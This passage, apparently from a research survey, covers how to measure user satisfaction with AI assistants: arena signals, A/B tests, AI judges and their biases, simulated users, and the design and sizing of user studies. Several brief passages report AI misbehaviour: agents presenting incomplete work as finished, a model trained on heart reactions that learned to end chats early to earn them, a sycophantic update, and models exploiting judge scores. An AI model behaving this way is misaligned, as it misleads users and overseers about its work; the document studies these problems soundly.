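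Only the first three depend on what the user does. Arena's launch announcement also mentioned file downloads. Arena logged more than 50,000 of them in a week with 160,480 tasks, but did not score them as one of its five signals. Leaving them out seems sensible, since people often have to download a file to find out whether it's any good.

By November 2026, Arena (2026) had four signals with equal weight, having dropped tool hallucination. For each signal, the basic calculation is

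net improvement = average result with this model − average result across all models

Random assignment makes this fairer than comparing people who chose their own models, because each model should get a similar mix of users and opening tasks. But each model's score is still relative to the average across models. If nine models each complete 60% of tasks and a tenth is added that completes 80%, the average rises to 62%, and each of the nine falls from 0 to −2 points even though its completion rate hasn't changed.

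Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much the choice of signals matters. On 22 November, after more than a million sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 led the 69 models by 107 points. On task completion alone, it was second, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its large lead must come mostly from the other signals. Fable's median task took an hour and cost $33.11, compared with 26 minutes and $8.60 for Claude Opus 5.5, which was second overall. Someone who had to wait and pay might well prefer Opus.

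About 10% of the tasks in Arena's one-week sample involved images or video, so the overall agent ranking covers some multimodal use, but it doesn't show how satisfied people were with those tasks.

### The steerability mistake

Arena changed its steerability score on 30 September. The old score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a correction, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit.

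Suppose two models each take 100 turns. Model A makes 40 mistakes that users correct, and it fixes 32 of them. Model B makes 5 such mistakes and fixes 3. The old score would be 80% for A and 60% for B, although B's users had far fewer mistakes to correct.

The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. If a turn passed whenever the user had nothing to correct, A would score 60% and B 95%. Arena's actual formula also gives more weight to repeated corrections than to a single correction that the model resolves immediately.

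Bash recovery had the same problem, because it covered only sessions where a command had failed. Arena replaced it on 12 October with a measure of failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. Both original signals sounded reasonable but left out the sessions that had gone best. Anyone defining such a signal should work out what a perfect session would score.

The new steerability score may count a turn as a success when the user misses a mistake and so doesn't correct it. Users can miss mistakes because, as Arena has observed, agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished. Since October, Arena has had a separate index that counts such false claims. Its help page of 18 November still gives the old definition of steerability, so readers may want to check which definition a score uses.

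### A/B tests and retention

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in behaviour that is too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the version. Companies often measure retention, the share of users who are still active some time later.

Meta relies on such tests for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues report that seven of eight new models increased engagement in seven-day tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how many people engage) and 19.4% in depth (how much they engage). This is good evidence that people used the characters more, but not that they were better off. A week is also too short to find out whether the interest lasts.

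Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a more direct sign of satisfaction, the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. People who gave hearts on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active then.

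They then trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in A/B tests. Next, they used the predictions as a reward in training and gave three versions to random groups of users, with at least a million prompts per group.

| Version | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
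|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Small reward | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Larger reward | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from another model, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' preferences. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the larger reward learned to say goodbye too soon, sometimes turn after turn. Both rewarded versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. They also became more cheerful, so some of the extra hearts may reflect real enjoyment.

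The link between hearts and retention doesn't make hearts a good measure of benefit. A 28% increase takes hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the relationship above would predict that this increase raises the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The link more likely exists because people who already like the assistant both give hearts and come back.

The 9.7% increase is also uncertain. Han and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, but they calculated it as if every prompt were independent. Because one user can give many hearts, the correct interval is probably wider and might include zero.

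Retention is harder to fake than a heart reaction, but it is also an unreliable measure of satisfaction. People may return because an assistant is useful, because they are lonely or because it flatters them. GPT-4o's sycophantic update, for example, did well in its A/B test. A better assistant can also reduce use if it solves a problem in one message instead of six.

### When the better model scores lower

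An A/B test can favour the worse model even if users know exactly what is good for them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with emails. Two models each get 100 users, who all start by asking for a routine email, such as one to reschedule a meeting. A draft counts as a success if the user copies it.

A user who gets an unusable draft leaves. A user who gets a usable but generic draft asks for another routine email, while one who gets an excellent draft trusts the model with a harder task, such as raising a concern about the team's direction. The old and new models both write usable routine emails 90% of the time, but the old model's emails are excellent 10% of the time and the new model's are excellent 80% of the time.

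| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests: routine, difficult | 80, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Success in second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at everything, and on an equal mix of routine and difficult emails it would score 80% to the old model's 60%. It does worse in the A/B test because people give it harder tasks. A benchmark with fixed questions would rank these models correctly.

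Success could also rise because a model steers people towards easy requests. A new model's strengths may not show at first, because users have learned from the old one not to ask for certain things. Li recommends reporting what people asked for and how well each model did on each type of task. The two methods should agree when the new model is much better and users' requests change little.

The same could easily happen with images. Someone who gets a good reading of a printed menu may then trust the model with a harder task, such as reading a handwritten letter, and its success rate would fall as a result.

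### Signals in voices and photos

Speech can give more evidence of satisfaction than text, since people can sound annoyed without saying so. In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Bartłomiejczyk and colleagues (2026) had 49 people use voice assistants with three personas in three scenarios, and found that some features of participants' speech correlated with their ratings of satisfaction and experience. Every participant tried all three personas, so the researchers could compare each person's speech across them. An assistant hearing someone for the first time has no earlier speech to compare, so it could mistake a naturally flat voice for boredom.

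*Hear2Act* (2026) tests whether models can use such cues during a conversation. A user might say "okay, that could work" in a tone that makes clear the recommendation hasn't resolved their concern. In one version of the test, the model is given a label for whether the concern is resolved. In another, it must first work this out from the user's voice. A model that does well only with the label can respond to a user it has been told is unhappy, but can't detect the unhappiness from the voice.

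There is much less work on images. The closest equivalent to rephrasing a question is probably taking another photo, which is just as ambiguous. The user may be trying again after a useless reply or responding to a request for a better picture. A rule that treated every repeat photo as a sign of dissatisfaction would count against a model that requested one because glare hid the dose on a medicine label.

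## Can an AI judge stand in for users?

An AI judge can stand in for users when ranking models that clearly differ in quality, on kinds of requests where someone has already compared the judge's ratings with people's. It is much less reliable at scoring single replies, comparing models of similar quality, or telling whether users were satisfied. Many multimodal judges also barely use the image.

### From arena conversations to a benchmark

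VisionArena-Bench imitates an arena without the voters. Chou and colleagues built it like this:

1. Take conversations from the arena and keep the English ones with a single user message.
2. Group them by topic, using both the image and the text, and draw equally from every topic to get 500 prompts.
3. Have each model answer all 500. GPT-4o then compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, on a five-point scale.
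4. Repeat the comparison with the two answers in the opposite order.
5. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, as an arena does with votes.

WildVision-Bench also has 500 prompts from real users and GPT-4o as the judge, but compares each answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o judged its own answers too, and preferred them to Sonnet's 403 times out of 500. The arena's users also ranked GPT-4o first by a wide margin, so this result may not be only a bias toward its own answers.

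Chou and colleagues compared both benchmarks with the live image ranking of 23 October 2024, for 16 models.

| | VisionArena-Bench | WildVision-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The 16 models make 120 pairs, so VisionArena-Bench put about 6 pairs in the wrong order and WildVision-Bench about 18.

Five months earlier, WildVision-Bench had a rho of 0.94 with the ratings in its own arena. The later comparison used different models and a different site, where users asked more about science and code, so age alone doesn't explain the drop. VisionArena-Bench had an advantage because it was tested against the site its prompts came from, and it would probably do worse elsewhere too.

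The WildVision results also suggest that the judge may be biased against short replies. Among the 21 models in both lists, users ranked Gemini Pro Vision joint fifth and CogVLM ninth, while the judge ranked them ninth and twelfth. They were the only two models in the users' top ten whose replies averaged under 90 tokens.

### Right ranking, wrong verdicts

A judge can rank models correctly while getting many single cases wrong. Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4V pairs of conversations from their arena and compared its choices with users' votes. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

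κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The judge and users agreed 78% of the time when only clear wins counted. Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.56. When ties and "both bad" were included, agreement fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34.

Two human experts agreed with users at a kappa of 0.59 on 100 battles. Given that kappa, their raw agreement of 72.5% implies chance agreement of about a third, so they could probably also choose ties. If so, the fair comparison is between the experts' kappa of 0.59 and the judge's 0.34.

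GPT-4V had particular trouble recognising when both replies were bad, and "both bad" votes are the most informative about whether users were satisfied. The general-purpose judges in UXBench similarly rated disliked replies too favourably.

A ranking can hide these errors or be reversed by them, depending on which model they favour. Suppose users prefer model A on 300 of 500 prompts and model B on the other 200, and a judge agrees with them on 390 prompts, or 78%. If its 110 errors are spread evenly across the prompts, it wrongly gives 66 of A's wins to B and 44 of B's wins to A, so A still leads by 278 to 222. But if B writes longer replies and every error favours the longer reply, B wins by 310 to 190, although the agreement rate is still 78%.

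A high rank correlation therefore shows that the errors mostly cancelled out for the models tested, but they may not for a new model with an unusual style.

### Criteria written for each question

One way to reduce errors is to tell the judge what a good answer contains. *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for 420 questions about images. Six volunteers wrote one to three criteria for each question. For a photo of a mushroom, the answer has to identify it as *Galerina marginata*, say that it isn't edible and rely on what the photo shows. Other criteria allow a range, such as 165 to 175 cm for a woman's height.

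Four students then judged 252 pairs of answers. GPT-4V agreed with their majority 88.0% of the time with the criteria and 82.8% without them. That gain amounts to roughly a dozen comparisons, so its exact size is uncertain. A text-only GPT-4, also without the criteria, agreed 83.0% of the time using a caption and a list of detected objects, so GPT-4V did better with the image only when it also had the criteria.

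Even with the criteria, a judge's preference for an answer doesn't show that the answer is helpful. In the height example, one model estimated 3 feet (91 cm) and the other 5 feet (152 cm) or less. GPT-4V chose the second, which was closer to the range but still below it. The criteria may also omit things that matter to a person who needs the answer, because the volunteers wrote them.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, wrote criteria for each kind of request instead. For their text-only benchmark, URS, 712 people in 23 countries contributed 1,846 real conversations and labelled each with one of six intents, such as factual questions, advice or leisure. GPT-4 then scored ten assistants' replies to each question, using the intent, five matching criteria and a reference answer worth 8 out of 10.

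GPT-4's URS scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the satisfaction that 420 participants reported, but the correlation compares averages for the six intents, not the ten assistants. People were happier with assistants for factual questions than for leisure, and GPT-4 also gave higher scores to factual answers. Shuffling the assistants' names would not change the average for each intent, so the correlation would stay the same. It therefore doesn't measure whether URS can identify the assistant that people will like best. Even as a comparison of intents it is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.99.

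Wang and colleagues compared assistants separately. Five annotators judged 400 pairs of replies, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark. This comparison is more relevant, but it measures the annotators' preferences rather than the satisfaction of the people who asked the questions. They also point out that a single-turn test may give an assistant a lower score for asking the user for more detail, even when that would have led to a better answer.

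### Judges that don't check the image

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers about an image, then removed the image and asked again. On one set of human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4o matched people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement dropped from 66.9% to 64.9%.

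The judges seemed to choose the answer that offered more information. For example, one question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the photo didn't show the name, while the other gave a made-up name and said it was on a bench. The judge chose the made-up name, even though the same model gave the right answer when asked the question directly.

GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Overall agreement looked acceptable because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the comparisons. With equal numbers of both, it would have been about 56%.

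GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, so its gap of 59 points may be exaggerated. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 41 points on the same labels. Length explains only part of GPT-4o's gap, which was still 45 points when the answers were nearly equal in length.

Zou and colleagues' partial solution is to have the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one reference and compare each original answer with it. This raised GPT-4o's overall agreement to 75.8%. In cases where the less informative answer was better, agreement rose to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

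Lee, Park and Im (2026) found very large differences between the 26 models they tested as judges in *MM-JudgeBias*. They had each model score replies from 1 to 10, then changed the image or the question and had it score the same replies again. They divided each drop in score by the largest possible drop, so 1 means the score fell to the minimum and 0 means it didn't fall.

| Change | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
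|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated image | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Black image and no question | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| No question | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At these averages, a reply that first got a 9 would, with a black image, get about 7.5 from GPT-5.1 but 1.7 from Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 always detected a question that didn't fit the reply, but it barely lowered its scores when the question was missing. Gemini 3 Pro also reacted little to a missing question, although it was very good at detecting a missing image.

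A missing image is an unusual input, and a judge may treat the reply as describing a real image. But GPT-5.1's judgments also changed little when the image was unrelated, which is harder to justify. Instructions to inspect the image, question and reply separately raised GPT-5 mini's overall reliability score somewhat, from 0.61 to 0.65.

The study has no human scores, so it can't show how closely Gemini 3 Pro matches users. It does show that some judges take the image into account, and that swapping the images is an easy way to test a judge for this.

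### Length, position and style

People also prefer longer replies, so a judge is biased only to the extent that its preference is stronger than theirs. For spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a text benchmark, found that the gap varies by model. GPT-4o mini favoured longer replies by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. Developers could apply style control to judges' verdicts too.

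Recent models still show position bias. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position after the two texts were swapped in 55.6% of pairs from one dataset. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50%. Judging each pair in both orders, as VisionArena-Bench does, prevents position bias from favoring either side, but verdicts that change with the order still don't show which text is better.

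*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a confident tone among the features that text judges reward even when the content is wrong. Crowdworkers showed the same bias in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. A judge with this bias may predict users' votes quite well, but it will be no better than users at catching an answer that misreads a medicine label.

Judges can also favour models from their own family. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the correct answers and had it score three models on 280 text, audio, video and image tasks. In all four formats, its average scores ranked the models in the same order as three human annotators' average scores.

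But the AI judge scored the Gemini model higher than the annotators did in every format, by an average of 0.27 points out of 5, and scored the other two models lower on average. With so few tasks, this could be chance, or the judge may use more of the scale than the annotators did. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a judge may also prefer its own text because that text is better. Using a judge from a company with no model in the comparison avoids the question of whether it favors its own company's model.

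### Simulated users

An AI can also simulate a user by taking part in the conversation, rather than only judging it afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 text-based airline and shop tasks, with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

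The simulators were easier to serve than the people. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also rarely complained and tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might say only that they need help with a return. The people were role-playing too, so real customers could be even harder to serve.

GPT-5.1 also filled in the survey that people had completed after each conversation. It gave the assistant higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for task success. The benchmark's automatic check was no substitute for people's judgment either, as they considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

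The inflated success rate would matter less if simulators inflated every assistant's results equally. Zhou and colleagues mostly used one assistant, so their study can't show whether they do. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. It used 909 real conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents, and simulators given a profile of the user's background and message style reached a correlation (rho) of about 0.7 with human ratings.

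Training a model to imitate users might help, but the evidence conflicts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that its model, UserLM-8b, gave a more realistic estimate of GPT-4o's performance on coding and maths than an ordinary assistant model did when playing the user. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, UserLM-8b resembled people less than most general models did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It may be too small to follow a complicated role.

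Evidence on multimodal simulated users is thinner. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built simulated people who cook, tidy a flat or change phone settings while an assistant watches and gives advice. The simulated people make mistakes and differ in skill, trust and patience. With the best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, they completed only 53.5% of the tasks in time.

In a human study, the benchmark's quality scores matched participants' preferences 78.5% of the time. That supports the scoring but doesn't show that real cooks would make the same mistakes or react to advice the same way. For speech, scores from τ-Voice's simulated calls were only weakly related to users' preferences in the Speech Agent Arena.

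### When to trust a judge, and for how long

An AI judge is best used to narrow down many candidates before people try the remaining few. It is also reasonable for comparing two versions of one model, as long as the change hasn't affected length or tone, because most of the judge's biases will then apply equally to both. It shouldn't be used to choose between leading models from different companies, where the gaps are small and the styles differ. Its scores also can't be read as levels of user satisfaction.

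None of these studies establishes how often to check a judge against fresh human data. WildVision-Bench's drop from 0.94 to 0.80 within five months suggests checking at least every few months, although much of that drop may have come from the change of site. A new judge, a new generation of models or a new kind of request is a better reason to recheck than the passage of time. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from each domain, then checking whether the ranking of assistants stays the same. Checking whether the judge's errors favour one model or style is also worthwhile.

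Checking an AI judge against people matters most when developers train a model on the judge's scores. The model can then improve its score by producing whatever the judge rates highly, and in cases like the park photo, GPT-4o would reward the wrong answer about three times out of four. Zheng and colleagues trained a small assistant with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the simulated user. The assistant's success rate rose by 8.9 points with that simulator but by only 3.3 points in a separate evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The experiment was small and didn't test the trained assistant with people, but it suggests that much of the gain was specific to the simulator used in training.

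Developers can make this easier to detect by keeping some prompts secret, as Lu and colleagues planned to do, or by withholding the criteria, as Ge and colleagues do. They can also use one judge for training and another for testing. But a second judge won't reveal a fault that both share, and most judges in Zou and colleagues' tests strongly favoured the more informative answer. After training against a judge, developers therefore need new human comparisons before treating a higher score as an improvement for users.

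## How is a user experience study designed, and how large must it be?

A user experience study starts from a decision, and its size depends mostly on the smallest difference that would change that decision. Suppose a company has a phone app that reads documents and labels aloud, mainly for blind and low-vision people, and must choose between its current model, A, and a newer one, B. If each person tries both models, about 160 people could be enough. If each person tries only one, the study could need nearly 600.

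### The claim and the users

The company could test two claims, that users prefer B's readings to A's and that B doesn't make serious errors more often, because "Is B better?" is too vague to test. The second claim is needed because people can be quite happy with an app that misreads labels, as the VisionPal diary study suggested. Before collecting data, the company decides that a 55 to 45 preference for B is the smallest that would justify switching. It also lists what counts as a serious error, such as a wrong dose, a missed allergen or the wrong amount on a bill.

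The participants should be blind and low-vision adults, because sighted crowdworkers, though cheaper, take better photos and can check a reading by looking at the label. The company should also recruit older people, since preferences in HUMAINE varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics.

A user experience study has to assign models to participants at random instead of simply comparing people who already use each one, because those groups differ to begin with. In *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, Lewis and Sauro surveyed 153 American users and counted how many of ten technical activities each person ticked on a checklist. The average was 4.7 for ChatGPT users, 5.8 for Gemini users and 7.0 for Claude users.

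### Real tasks or assigned ones?

When participants photograph their own post and groceries, the company learns how the models cope with real needs and real photos. But those photos vary in difficulty, and nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the study also needs prepared photos of similar difficulty with known answers.

So the company also mails every participant the same ten items, such as empty medicine boxes and made-up bills. Nobody has to take real medicine based on a model's reading. Participants use five items with each model, and the company varies which five. Two of the ten have a torn label, and the model should say that the text is missing.

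For each assigned task, the researchers record three things:

- Success is whether the participant ends up with the right answer, for example the expiry date.
- Errors are false statements in the model's reading, whether or not the participant noticed them.
- Time runs from opening the camera to giving the answer.

These can differ, because a model may read every word correctly but take so long to reach the date that the participant gives up. A study must also report time alongside success, because otherwise a model that instantly misreads the dose would look best.

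Studies of AI assistants rarely include such checks. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (Seaborn, 2025) reviewed 58 reports on the user experience of ChatGPT and found that 92% of their 143 measures were self-reports.

### One model or two, and for how long?

If each person uses only one model, their rating can't be affected by having used the other. But the groups have to be large, because some people rate everything 5 and others rate everything 3. In a crossover design, each person uses both models in turn, so researchers can compare two ratings from the same person. Half start with model A and half with model B, because people may get better at taking photos or grow tired during the study.

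A crossover design suits this app because people use it repeatedly for similar tasks. It would be a bad choice for studying something people do only once, such as learning to use the app.

Each participant uses each model for two weeks, because a reading app has to work with whatever post arrives from day to day and in poor light at home. The ten-minute conversations in HUMANS would be too short to test this. Gan and colleagues chose that length after pilot tests because it allowed 15 to 25 turns without tiring people.

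Two weeks also gives novelty effects some time to fade. People may rate a new model highly because it is new, or poorly because it isn't what they are used to. The researchers decide in advance to exclude the first three days with each model from the main analysis, and they plot the ratings by day. If ratings of B are still falling at the end of the two weeks, the period was too short.

At the end, each participant hears both models read ten of the participant's earlier photos, chosen at random, and votes on each pair of readings. The two readings play one after the other in random order, and the models aren't named. Both models use the same synthetic voice at the same volume and speed, since the company is choosing a model and could change the voice separately. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution in TalkArena, displaying text replies character by character so that users couldn't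 recognise a model by the way its text arrived.

### Which questionnaire?

| Scale | What people rate | How well it suits AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Ten statements about ease of use | Well tested for software in general, but says little about whether answers are right |
| User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) | 26 pairs of opposite words, such as slow and fast | Validated for interactive products, with no items specific to conversation |
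| Mean opinion score (MOS) | One audio clip at a time, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) | Standard for synthetic speech, but covers only how it sounds |
| Conversational Agent Scale for User Experience (CASUX) | 34 items on nine qualities, such as humanness and etiquette | Made for conversational agents, but needs testing with multimodal models |

The SUS alternates positive statements ("I thought the system was easy to use") with negative ones ("I found the system very cumbersome to use"). People answer each from 1 to 5, and the score is

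SUS = 2.5 × ( Σ(x − 1) over the positive items + Σ(5 − x) over the negative items )

Someone who answers 4 to every positive item and 2 to every negative one scores 75 out of 100. According to Lewis and Sauro, the average across more than 500 products is 68. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all scored in the mid-70s or higher, with no significant differences between them. But with about 50 users per product, the survey would probably have missed any difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

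The SUS wouldn't help much in choosing between A and B. Most of its items concern the app's functions and how hard they are to learn, and these are the same with either model. It is still worth giving once after each period, in case one model is so slow or erratic that the whole app feels worse.

Besides usability, the UEQ's word pairs measure attractiveness, clarity, efficiency, dependability, stimulation and novelty. For this app, efficiency and dependability matter most, and a high novelty score after two days wouldn't mean much. Researchers have used the SUS and the UEQ with AI systems, but that doesn't validate the scales for this purpose. *Would you let a humanoid play storytelling with your child?* (2025) used both with a robot that runs on a language model, and *Treadstone* (2026) used the SUS to test a data analysis platform.

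MOS would be useful if the company were choosing a voice. It works less well when both voices are good, because the ratings bunch near the top. A comparison test can then pick up smaller differences. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes this test as a rating from −3 (A is much worse than B) to +3 (A is much better). Loudness and the choice of speaker also affect how natural a voice sounds, according to *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025). *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds playback conditions and the listener's mood.

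Mean opinion scores from different years aren't comparable either, because listeners' idea of "excellent" changes as they hear better systems (*MUSHRA-1S*, 2025). The same probably applies to ratings of answers, which is a good reason to retest the old model alongside the new one.

CASUX fits a talking assistant most closely. In *User Experience with Artificial Intelligence Based Conversational Agents*, Faruk (2024) developed it through six studies, including interviews and lab experiments, and built two test agents with Amazon's Alexa Development Kit. Users cared more about humanness in social tasks, and about practicality and proficiency in functional ones. Reading a gas bill is a functional task, so the company could use only the practicality and proficiency parts of CASUX, but it would have to check that they still work without the rest.

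One plain question is enough for the main rating. The app asks "How well did that reading meet your need?" after a random third of uses, and the user answers on a scale from 1 to 6. Asking every time would be tiresome, and letting users choose when to give a rating would mostly attract those who are annoyed or delighted.

### Does the rating measure satisfaction?

Even a single question needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Blind Spot in Human-centered AI Evaluation*, van der Maden and Zhu (2024) recommend following the steps psychologists use to develop a scale. Psychologists define what they want to measure, write items based on people's experiences, have others review the items, try them out, drop the bad ones, and then test reliability and validity. Many studies skip the last step. Seaborn found evidence of validation for only 26% of the measures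 used with ChatGPT.

The company can do a simple version in a pilot. It first interviews ten or so users about good and bad readings and checks that they understand the question as intended. It then asks some participants to rate readings with known faults, such as a letter with half the paragraphs missing. If they notice that something is missing but their ratings don't fall, the question is measuring something else, perhaps how pleasant the voice is.

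Trust needs more care, because more of it isn't always better. After each assigned task, the researchers could ask whether the participant would act on the reading without checking it. They would then calculate

appropriate reliance = share of correct readings accepted − share of wrong readings accepted

Someone who accepts 95% of correct readings and 85% of wrong ones scores 10 points, the difference between the two rates. Someone who accepts 80% of correct readings and 30% of wrong ones scores 50. The second person is much safer but trusts the app less, so an ordinary trust rating would rank the first person higher.

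van der Maden and Zhu also warn that fixed scales assume a fairly stable product, while language models change quickly and people use them for many different things. A question that works for printed labels may need another pilot once the app can hold a conversation about a tax form.

### How many people?

Studies usually aim for 5% significance and 80% power. If users have no preference between the models, the study has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. If the real preference is 55 to 45, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. In the formulas, these targets become 1.96 and 0.84, the corresponding points on a normal curve.

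For votes, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

where 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split vote and 0.05 is the distance from 50% to 55%. This assumes that all the votes are independent. Votes from the same person usually aren't, because someone who likes short readings will keep choosing the shorter one. With m votes per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the total has to be larger by a factor of

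1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the study needs about 1,490 votes.

| Votes per person | Total votes | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 5 | 1,098 | 220 |
| 10 | 1,490 | 149 |
| 20 | 2,274 | 114 |
| 50 | 4,626 | 93 |

Collecting ten votes per person instead of one greatly reduces the number of people the study needs, but going from 20 to 50 reduces it very little. The study needs at least 79 people, however often each one votes. These figures assume a correlation of 0.1 between votes from the same person, which is a guess until the pilot. If the correlation is 0.3, a study with ten votes per person would need 291 people.

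Ties slightly increase the number of people needed. If one vote in ten is a tie, as in HUMAINE's votes on the overall winner, each person gives nine usable votes and the study needs 157 people.

Ratings follow a similar formula. To detect a 0.3-point difference when ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 and each person rates only one model, the number per model is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.3² / 0.3² ≈ 295

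or 590 people in all. The standard deviation is realistic, since the standard errors that Gan and colleagues report for overall satisfaction imply values from 1.0 to 1.6 for different systems. At those extremes, the number per model would be about 175 or 450. HUMANS had about 111 conversations per system, enough to detect a difference of about half a point.

In the crossover, the number is multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between each person's ratings of the two models. The study needs 148 people in total if r is 0.5, and 236 if r is 0.2.

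The company therefore aims for 160 people who finish, and recruits 200 in case a fifth drop out. Each person does five assigned tasks with each model, which gives 800 tasks per model. About 600 per model would be enough to detect a fall in errors from 10% to 5%, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person.

Measuring rarer errors requires more photos but not more participants. At the diary study's rate, 160 participants would take about 8,800 photos in four weeks. The researchers can run both models on every photo and check only those where the readings differ in an important way, plus a random sample of the rest. If exactly one of the two models makes a serious error on 6% of the photos, the 95% interval for the difference in error rates would be about ±1.3 percentage points, after allowing for each person contributing many photos.

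Many evaluations are much too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that a common design in language research, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only large differences, equivalent to at least 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A study also looks stronger than it is when its analysis ignores that the same person rated several items. Accounting for this raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 in one dataset in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026).

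### Analysis and stopping

The researchers write down the analysis before they see the results. For ratings, they fit a mixed-effects model:

rating = average + β (if the model is B) + γ (if it is the second period) + person + error

Here β is B's advantage, γ captures any general change over time, and the person term accounts for people who always rate high or low. For votes, the researchers calculate B's win rate and estimate its confidence interval by resampling people, because resampling individual votes would treat votes from the same person as independent.

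They also agree what each result will mean:

- If users prefer B and the interval for its extra serious errors stays below two percentage points, the company switches.
- If users prefer B but it fails the error test, the company keeps A.
- If there is no clear preference, the company picks the cheaper model, provided it passes the error test.

The study stops when 160 people have finished. If the researchers instead tested the data at ten evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive when the models are equally good would rise from 5% to about 19%. One early test is fine if it has a much stricter threshold. For example, they can test at 0.5% halfway through and still use 4.8% at the end. A dangerous fault, such as repeated misreading of doses, is a reason to stop at once, whatever the test results.

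With 160 people, the company's study can miss small preferences within subgroups. If half of the participants are over 55, the study can detect a preference of about 57 to 43 among those 80 people, but not one of 55 to 45.

### What if the model changes?

A hosted model can change during a four-week study even if the company doesn't change its app. The researchers should request a fixed version from the provider and save the version name with every reply. In Seaborn's review, 36% of the reports didn't state which version of ChatGPT people had used.

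The researchers can also run the same 50 test photos through both models each morning. If the number of errors moves well outside its usual daily range, something has probably changed. Because half the participants are using each model at any time, a change to the app affects both about equally. But if only one model changes, the researchers have to analyse the data from before and after the change separately, and may need to extend the study.

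A newer model may be released before the results are ready. The company can reuse the tasks, the questions and (with permission) the photos, but it needs new ratings and votes for the new model.

### The cost of comparing more models

N models form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. TalkArena collected 500 votes on each pair and paid participants $2.50 for ten votes, or 25 cents per vote. The table gives the cost before the recruitment platform's fees.

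| Models | Pairs | Votes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | $125 |
| 6 | 15 | 7,500 | $1,875 |
| 20 | 190 | 95,000 | $23,750 |

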